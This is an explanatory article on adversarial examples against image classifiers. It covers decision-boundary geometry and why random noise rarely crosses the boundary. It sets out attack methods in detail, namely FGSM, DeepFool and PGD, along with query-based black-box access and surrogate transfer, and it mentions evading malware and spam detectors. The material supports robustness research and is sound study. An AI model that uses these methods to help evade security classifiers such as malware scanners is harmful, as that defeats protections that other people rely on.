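# Why adversarial examples require knowledge of a classifier's decision boundaries, and how attackers obtain it

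## What are decision boundaries and adversarial examples?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or emails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. In images the change is often too faint for a person to see. *ML Attack Models* (Lin, Dang and colleagues, 2021) shows a typical case, in which the image classifier Inception v3 correctly labels a photograph of a cat but labels an altered copy a bookcase, with 99.83% confidence. No pixel in the copy differs from the original by more than 3 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

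Random changes of that size would almost always have left the label unchanged. To make such a copy, an attacker needs some information about the classifier's decision boundary, the place in the space of all possible pictures where the label stops being "cat". Attackers can locate it in several ways. Some read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while others see only the labels it returns.

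### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture). Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. The list is a point in d-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. The classifier is a function that computes one score for each class from this list, and the class with the highest score is the label. Most neural networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities or confidences. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

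The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class. During an attack, the current class is the one the classifier gave the original input. The label stays the same while the margin is positive and changes once it is negative. Where the margin is zero, the input is on the decision boundary, which *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines as the set of points where the two highest scores tie. The boundary divides the space of inputs into regions, each with a single label.

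Two dimensions are enough to see this. Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and inputs that consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Let the score of A be 3x₁ + 4x₂ and let the score of B always be 5. The margin of A is then

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

At (3, 1), class A scores 13 and class B scores 5, so the label is A and the margin is 8. At (0, 0), the margin is −5 and the label is B. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which runs through (−1, 2) and (3, −1).

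The gradient of the margin lists the rates at which the margin changes with each coordinate. Here it is (3, 4), so adding one unit to x₁ raises the margin by 3, and adding one unit to x₂ raises it by 4. Suppose an attacker starts at (3, 1) and wants the label B. Moving 4 units right and 3 units down leaves the margin unchanged, because the first move adds 12 and the second subtracts 12. An attacker who keeps moving in this direction never reaches the boundary, because the path is parallel to it. The margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient, (−3, −4), which is perpendicular to the boundary.

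The normal vector at a point on the boundary is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, and it is locally the shortest way across. The margin's gradient at that point points along the normal vector. This is because the margin stays at zero as you move along the boundary, so the gradient has no component in any direction within the boundary. For a linear classifier like this one, the gradient is the same at every point. A neural network's boundary curves, so the normal vector near one photograph can differ from the normal vector near another.

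### The attack as a search

A perturbation is the change r that the attacker adds to the original input x. Papers commonly measure its size in two ways. The ℓ2 size is the perturbation's ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. One perturbation can be larger than another by the first measure and smaller by the second. For example, suppose the pixels of an MNIST digit range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 on both measures. ε is the largest size that the rules of the attack allow.

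The attacker then searches for the smallest r that makes the margin at x + r negative. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed nearly this problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 size of r while requiring the classifier to give the new image a label they chose and every pixel to stay within its legal range. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is at right angles to the decision boundary, and that its length is the distance from the input to the boundary (1.6 for the point (3, 1)).

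Many attacks instead fix ε in advance and look within that limit for the perturbation that pushes the margin furthest below zero. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, consider this the better test of security. They argue that minimal perturbations are good for measuring a classifier's sensitivity, but that a real attacker who can make a larger perturbation will do so to get the wrong label with high confidence.

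The limit must also keep the image's true class the same. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a bookcase. This would change the classifier's label without any knowledge of the boundary, but the new label would be correct. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, notes that the evaluations it reviewed assume the perturbed image still belongs to its original class. This assumption is fairly safe for faint changes to photographs, but it gets weaker as ε grows.

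Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. This distinction disappears when there are only two classes, but it is large when there are a thousand. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region belonging to a class in a linear classifier as a flat-sided body. On each face, the score of another class equals that of the current class. An untargeted attacker can leave through the nearest face, but a targeted attacker has to reach the region of the chosen class, which may lie behind a much more distant face or may not touch the starting region at all. This need not prevent targeted attacks in practice. Szegedy and colleagues altered unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

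### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on what the target model reveals. A query consists of one input sent to the model and the answer it returns, which can contain a lot of information or very little. The levels of access compare as follows for the point (3, 1) in the two-class example.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | At the point (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every score and every gradient, at any input, with no need for queries | scores 13 and 5, gradient (3, 4) |
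| All scores | one score per class for each query | A: 13, B: 5 |
| Top few scores | the leading labels and their scores for each query | A: 13 (if only the top one) |
| Label alone | the winning label for each query | A |
| No access | no answers of any kind | nothing |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights, and therefore a working copy from which to compute the gradient directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges in its official terminology that this is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

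Everything else is usually called "black-box". When the answer contains scores, the attack is score-based. A full set of scores gives the exact margin at the queried point, but not the direction in which the margin falls. Services with few classes can easily return every score. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which returned a single probability, enough for a full set when there are only two classes. Services with thousands of classes tend to return only the highest scores. At that time, Google's Cloud Vision service gave scores for at most ten classes per image, and the scores did not add up to one. Suya and colleagues think attackers are most likely to meet this level of access in a deployed system, since ordinary customers have no use for scores on tens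 of thousands of labels. Only one of the attacks in their survey had been designed for it.

In a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees the classifier's top label but no scores or probabilities. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes this information as the sign of the margin. The attacker learns from each query which side of the boundary the input is on, but not how far away the boundary is. A face-recognition lock that reports "match" or "no match" works like this. Photo-tagging apps reveal slightly more because they return several ranked labels.

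The attacker with the least access cannot query the target at all. For example, a malware author trying to get past the scanner on a stranger's computer may have only one attempt and no chance to test it first. This attacker has to craft an adversarial example against a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that the target makes the same mistake.

An early experiment shows how many more queries an attack needs when a classifier returns less information. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same Inception v3 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and varied only what a query returned. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the network returned all the probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. At the price Clarifai then charged, $2.40 per thousand queries,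 attacking one image would cost less than $30 with all the probabilities and roughly $6,500 with only the top label. All three versions succeeded on at least 90% of the images. These figures are from 2018, and NIST now says that recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000 queries.

### Where the idea came from

The problem first appeared in spam filtering. In 2004 and 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, researchers showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words in a message, starting with those the filter weighted most heavily. In 2013 two groups independently showed that classifiers with curved boundaries, which many had hoped would be harder to fool, were vulnerable too. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient of a classifier's score downhill until harmful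 files passed as harmless. They did this to neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers as well as to linear ones. One linear detector, which counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files, almost always failed after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the resulting pictures looked the same as before. They named these pictures adversarial examples, and found them for every network they studied and every image they tried. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objected that many readers took the result for a defect of deep networks in particular, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem".

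The security paper also tested the attack without access to the target detector's weights or training data. The attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files fooled the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

### What "requires knowledge" means

That result shows that an attacker can learn enough about the decision boundary to create adversarial examples without possessing the model. The attack requires only approximate, local information about where the boundary lies. For a given input, this information must distinguish the directions in which the margin falls quickly from those in which it hardly changes.

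The attacker's information about the boundary can be rough. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who aims 60 degrees away from the best direction still crosses the line, after travelling twice the shortest distance. Whether that is close enough depends on ε. The information can also be local, since attacking one photograph requires no knowledge of the boundary near any other. Knowing the boundary is also different from knowing the weights. Doubling every number in the example gives the margin 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10, which belongs to a different model with the same boundary. An attacker who knows the boundary can fool either model without being able to tell which of the two it is.

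Every attacker starts with some knowledge of the classifier, as Biggio and Roli point out in response to papers that advertise "zero knowledge" attacks. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and what it is for, and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures it was trained on. This knowledge can determine whether an attack has any effect, even though it doesn't locate the decision boundary. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Hiding inactive code in the file will not change that detector's score.

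Attacks that use a surrogate model require knowledge of the target's decision boundary only in the loosest sense. An attacker who has never queried the target may still have information about its boundary if the surrogate's boundary is close to it near the input in question. Suya and colleagues therefore say that the success of such attacks depends on how similar the two models are "with respect to the relevant decision boundaries". Experiments are needed to determine how closely two separately trained models agree near that input.

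## Why does random noise rarely cross a boundary that lies close by?

An attacker who moves at 60 degrees to the normal vector travels twice the shortest distance to a flat boundary. A random direction in image space is nearly always far worse. Even for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a random direction is typically within about one degree of parallel to the boundary, so a long step along it can leave the label unchanged.

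### The length of a random step

Write r for the shortest distance from an input to a flat boundary, and n for the normal vector, scaled to length one and pointing towards the boundary. The attacker moves in a direction u, also of length one. The inner product ⟨n,u⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the two, and it gives the progress towards the boundary per unit of travel. The step therefore crosses after a distance of

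t = r / ⟨n,u⟩.

If the inner product is zero or negative, the step never crosses.

The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and because u's direction is random, each square averages 1/d. The squared component along n also averages 1/d, since u is still random if we rotate the axes so that one of them points along n. The inner product therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, so random noise has to be about √d times longer than the best perturbation to reach the boundary.

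CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, and ⟨n,u⟩ closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/55. A random step ten times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary crosses it only if ⟨n,u⟩ is more than 0.1, or 5.5 standard deviations above the average, which has a chance of about 1 in 70 million. At twenty times the shortest distance the chance is 1 in 360, and at 55 times it is 1 in 6. It never exceeds one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. In two dimensions, a random step of ten times the shortest distance would cross 47% of the time. Networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, for which d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

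Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d gap for linear classifiers and measured it on one that separates handwritten 4s from 5s. With every image scaled to a length of 1, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08, but random noise had to reach a length of 0.97, about 12 times as far, before 1% of noise directions changed the label. The bell curve gives the same ratio. 1% of random directions have an inner product above 2.33/√d with the shortest direction to the boundary, so with 784 pixels, noise must be about 12 times as long as the shortest distance for 1% of directions to cross.

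### The exchange rate between knowledge and perturbation size

Many attackers know something about the boundary but not everything. Suppose an attacker picks m random directions, learns how the margin changes along each of them, and knows nothing about the rest. The attacker can combine these directions freely, and the combinations form an m-dimensional subspace of the space of images. The best direction within the subspace is the projection of the normal vector onto it, like the shadow of a stick on the ground. A single random direction captures on average 1/d of the normal vector's squared length, so m of them capture m/d, and the projection has a length of about √(m/d). Dividing r by this length gives the size of the perturbation the attacker needs:

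r × √(d/m).

An attacker who learns about four times as many directions can halve the perturbation. For a 224-by-224 image, an attacker who knows one random direction needs a perturbation of roughly 388r. Knowing ten directions reduces this to 123r, and knowing 1,505, or 1% of the total, reduces it to 10r. Learning the remaining 99% shortens the perturbation only by another factor of ten. When r is tiny, 10r may still be too faint to see.

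Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, put exact bounds on this rate. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier with L classes. Let ‖r\*‖ be the ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and ‖r_S‖ the size of the smallest one within a random m-dimensional subspace. For any δ above zero,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r\*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r\*‖

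with a probability of at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Neither constant depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. For a linear classifier of 224-by-224 images with 1,000 classes, with m = 1,505 and δ = 0.00001, the smallest perturbation in the subspace is between 9.2 and 11.0 times the overall minimum with a probability of at least about 98%. The bounds are much looser for a single random direction, because its alignment with the shortest path to the boundary varies more by chance.

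The same paper tested the law on four neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For 1,000 images per network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation overall and the smallest within a random subspace. The table gives the average ratio between the two. LeNet is a small early network, and the two VGG networks are larger and built for ImageNet.

| Share of directions (m/d) | Predicted ratio | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F | VGG-19 |
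|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The measured ratios were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Individual images varied more, especially the MNIST digits, for which a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight. The researchers also built a perturbation entirely from randomly moved and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m at 228. According to the law, its length is about 15 times the minimum. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

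*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on the more recent ResNet50, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could change only a random selection of coordinates, and its success rate was plotted against ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the curves for different values of m nearly coincided once ε was multiplied by √(m/d), as the law predicts. Under an ℓ∞ limit, ε had to be multiplied by m/d instead, so an attacker confined to 1% of the coordinates needs changes 100 times as large, compared with 10 times under the ℓ2 limit. The factor is m/d because each coordinate can lower the margin by up to ε times its slope, and the total grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Even under the ℓ∞ limit, success dropped sharply only when the attack controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates.

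These rates hold for directions chosen at random. Godfrey and colleagues note that some subspaces are likely to give higher success rates, so an attacker who can guess where the useful directions lie can expect to succeed more often. This matters most to attackers who must estimate directions from queries.

### Curved boundaries

The law holds only if the boundary is fairly flat. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r around the photograph, random noise would cross it after a distance r, just as the best perturbation would. An attacker in a random subspace travels about r√(d/m), almost all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat one by about s²/2R. Since s² is about r²d/m here, the bend is small compared with r only if r/R is small compared with m/d.

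The condition in the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues has this form. They measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the point and stays on one side, and use the smaller of the two sides' balls. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. Suppose that for every class close enough to matter,

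κ × (distance to that class's boundary) ≤ 0.2m / (ζ₂d).

The √(d/m) law then still holds with a probability of at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, with an extra factor of 0.875 in the lower bound and 1.45 in the upper bound.

This condition is demanding. For a 224-by-224 image and a search through 1% of the directions, the radius of curvature has to be roughly 600 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, it has to be more than 750,000 times that distance. The researchers could not check the condition directly, because κ depends on the most sharply curved point of the entire boundary, so they drew two-dimensional cross-sections. The boundaries looked nearly straight except at junctions where the boundaries of different pairs of classes meet, and the condition does not cover those junctions. In one set of drawings, the curvature was low enough to satisfy the condition for a search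 through 0.1% of the directions (m = d/1,000).

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) have since measured curvature in networks for CIFAR-10. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. A random sideways step spreads over thousands of directions, so these opposite curves largely cancel, and the average curvature matters more than the extreme value that enters κ. This helps to explain why the law works so well even though its formal condition is so strict. In ordinary networks, the boundary tended to curve away from the photograph on average, which makes random noise even less likely to cross it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns, flattened the boundary and moved it further from the photograph.

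The same experiments show that the boundaries are not flat. Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that changes a photograph's label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones, up to 50. If the boundaries were flat, the search would end after nine perturbations, because CIFAR-10 has only nine other classes and a direction at right angles to all nine normal vectors never reaches any of their boundaries. On the real networks, they kept finding perturbations, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly. For the ordinary network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth. An attacker therefore has dozens of good directions. These are still few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of the input, and a random step has only about 13% of its length (√(50/3,072)) in the subspace they span.

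In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the curvature condition with a simpler one, that the boundary near the photograph fits between two parallel planes. Under this condition they extended the √d law to other kinds of noise, including noise that changes every pixel by a random amount up to a fixed limit, provided the normal vector is not unusually aligned with a few pixels. They tested a version of the law on VGG-19 with 30,000 photographs, adding noise only to nearly white pixels. Under the law, noise that changes the label 15% of the time should be between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the smallest perturbation, or 194 to 776 times. This approximately held, though the ratio could exceed the upper limit in photographs with many white pixels, possibly because white pixels are often background and noise confined to them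 is not random with respect to the boundary. The law also explains why most photographs kept their label after crude compression (rounding to 3 bits), despite obvious distortion.

### Inferring the distance from errors in noise

Random noise does sometimes change the label, and how often it does so indicates how close the boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the relation for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve amount with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, but its component along the normal vector has a standard deviation of only σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies gets the wrong label, a flat boundary must therefore lie at a distance of

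−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For example, let σ be 0.1 and the error rate 1%. In CIFAR-10 the noise then has a length of about 5.54, while the boundary is only 0.23 away.

Ford and colleagues compared the distances this formula predicts with the distances to the nearest errors that a gradient-based search could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The two were close for most images. When noise with σ at 0.08 was added to copies of a panda photograph, 0.1% of them were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The distance inferred from one kind of error can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest boundary.

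For a given error rate under noise, a flat boundary is best for the defender in the sense that it keeps typical noisy copies as far as possible from an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ (below one half) of noisy copies gets the wrong label, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. A flat boundary attains this limit. However, the theorem applies to typical noisy copies, and the original photograph could lie further from an error.

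The relationship between noise and boundary distance did not hold for one MNIST network. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small perturbations, yet it correctly labelled only 78.2% of digits with added noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white. Rounding erases small changes, but it also makes the boundary far from flat, so the formula does not apply.

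### Why the boundary is so close

The √d law gives the ratio between two distances, but it does not explain why the shorter one, r, is so small. If r were large, even the best perturbation would be easy to see. Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not agreed on one.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues attributed close boundaries to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. They imagined images with a single line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by total brightness, but its boundary is only a√d away, where d is the number of pixels, and this distance shrinks to zero as a does. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's orientation has its boundary 0.71 away, however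 small a is. But deep networks are far more flexible than quadratic classifiers and still have close boundaries, so inflexibility in this sense cannot be the whole explanation.

Other theorists have argued from geometry alone that almost every input would have an error nearby, whatever the classifier. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills a fair share of the volume comes close to nearly every point. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumptions behind these theorems on photographs shrunk to a range of resolutions. The theorems need each class to spread smoothly through the space of images, but each real class occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the space as resolution rose. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to make at higher resolutions, and the researchers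 leave the cause open. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined what lies on the other side of the boundary. For each class, they considered the region of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from images of pure noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

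(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the samples' variances along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and d if they vary equally along all of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the samples look like noise to a person. On this account, a network confidently labels an enormous variety of images "cat" that nobody would call a cat, and these images extend in so many directions that any photograph of a dog has some of them nearby.

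A simplified model supports the idea. If the region is a k-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random, the average squared distance to it from a random image is about

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as k rises to 3,072, so the distance itself falls from 22 to 7. Real boundaries are much closer. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 size of at most 1.7. The model reproduces the trend but not the actual distances.

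Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly after strong attacks, had regions that lay further from random images and had lower participation ratios, though even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250. The two measurements overlap, which weakens the correlation as evidence of a cause. When a region lies close to every noise image, each sample stays close to the noise it started from, which varies equally in all directions. The boundary's closeness can therefore produce a high participation ratio. A test on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, is consistent with this explanation, because a string of random letters gave about as high a ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

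## How does an attacker with the model's weights find the boundary?

An attacker who holds the model's weights can use a single calculation to find the margin's gradient, which is how fast the margin changes with each pixel. The gradient gives the combination of small changes that lowers the margin fastest, so the attacker does not need to try directions at random. But it is exact only at the original photograph and may point in a different direction closer to the boundary. White-box attacks differ mainly in how they handle this change in direction.

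### The gradient with respect to the input

A neural network computes its scores in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. If one pixel raises a number in the first layer by 2 per unit of brightness, and that number raises the margin by 3 per unit, then the pixel raises the margin by 6 per unit of brightness along this path. The pixel's total effect is the sum of its effects along all paths to the margin. A network has far too many paths to follow one by one, but backpropagation adds them up layer by layer, working back from the margin to the pixels. Developers use the same procedure in training to find the effect of every weight and adjust the weights, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

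The calculation takes one forward pass, which classifies the image and stores the intermediate numbers, and one backward pass of roughly the same length. Without backpropagation, the attacker could change one pixel value at a time and classify the image again after each change. That would take 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. Testing random directions instead wouldn't reduce the number of passes, because by the √(d/m) law the attacker would need to test all d of them to find the shortest perturbation.

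The two-dimensional example shows how to use the gradient. At (3, 1) the margin is 8 and its gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Moving straight against the gradient lowers the margin by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 away. The shortest perturbation by the ℓ2 measure is

r = −(8/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28).

It leads to (2.04, −0.28), where both classes score 5, and any longer step in the same direction gives the label B.

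The ℓ∞ measure counts only the largest change to any coordinate, so the attacker changes both by the same amount. Lowering each by s reduces the margin by 3s + 4s = 7s, and the attacker reaches the boundary at s = 8/7 ≈ 1.14. The ℓ2 solution is worse by this measure because it changes x₂ by 1.28. The ℓ∞ solution has an ℓ2 length of 1.62, slightly more than the ℓ2 solution's 1.6. For any linear margin f with gradient w, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is f divided by the length of w, and the ℓ∞ distance is f divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's components.

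### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the ℓ∞ solution to a neural network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it in this form:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class y, so it rises as p falls. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is ∇L, and "sign" replaces each component of that gradient with +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore changes by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

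Lin and colleagues derive the formula from a first-order approximation. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is about L(x, y) plus the inner product of ∇L and δ. If no component of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the inner product is largest when every component has magnitude ε and the same sign as the corresponding component of the gradient. For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker subtracts ε · sign(∇L(x, t)) instead, which raises the probability of t.

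Sign steps work because thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights of equal size w, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 picture. If every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072εw. If the signs are random, every number still moves by ε, but most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by √3,072 ≈ 55 times εw. With ε at 8/255 and w at 0.02, the aligned step changes the score by 1.9 and the random one by about 0.03.

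For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. In the original experiments, it raised such a classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. At the same ε, a neural network for all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network trained on digits with random noise of +ε or −ε at every pixel still mislabelled 86.2% of the FGSM images, as one would expect if random signs hardly ever line up with the signs FGSM chooses.

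FGSM relies on the gradient's signs staying the same over the whole distance ε, but they often change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, FGSM could not get every image mislabelled, however large they made ε.

There is some dispute about how linear networks are near a photograph. Many networks divide the input space into small regions within which every score is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these regions than a line in a random direction, which counts against the claim that the network is simply linear around the photograph. However, the number of crossings does not show how sharply the scores bend at each one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's score along the straight line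 from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial example, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Their perturbations were much smaller than those FGSM usually needs. The gradient at the photograph thus seems to be a good guide over short distances and a poorer one over longer ones.

### Repeated flat approximations: DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation and has no fixed ε. It treats the boundary as flat, moves to where a flat boundary would be, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. With two classes, each step is

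rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where f is the margin and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length. This is the formula that gave (−0.96, −1.28). With more classes, DeepFool computes a separate margin and gradient for each rival class, estimates the distance to each boundary and steps towards the nearest.

The first step reaches the boundary if it is flat, but a curved boundary can take several steps. Suppose the margin is x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the boundary is a circle of radius 1. The attacker starts at (3, 0), 2 units from the circle. The margin there is 8 and the gradient is (6, 0), so the first step goes 8/6 = 1.33 units to the left and ends at (1.67, 0), short of the circle. The next steps lead to (1.13, 0) and (1.008, 0). The points get very close to the circle but never cross it, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end.

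In this example the gradient always points at the nearest part of the boundary, but in general it may not. DeepFool does not check afterwards whether the boundary is closer somewhere else, and its inventors acknowledge that the greedy search may miss the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool was still a large improvement on FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image, while FGSM needed 4.7% to get 90% of images mislabelled. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 2.3% and 12%. This comparison favours DeepFool because it measures length in ℓ2, and FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. The optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 came close to DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 network, at 2.4%, but it took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool and 0.18 for FGSM.

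### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, keeps FGSM's fixed limit but takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. One step of size α is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

Π stands for projection. For the ℓ∞ limit, it moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keeps all pixels within the legal brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed an iterated FGSM of this kind. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from random points within the limit and studied how reliable it is.

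PGD can follow a curved boundary, but it only climbs the loss from its starting point, so it could get stuck on a low peak and miss an adversarial example elsewhere within the limit. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the limit, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. For each image, though, the peaks all had similar loss, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

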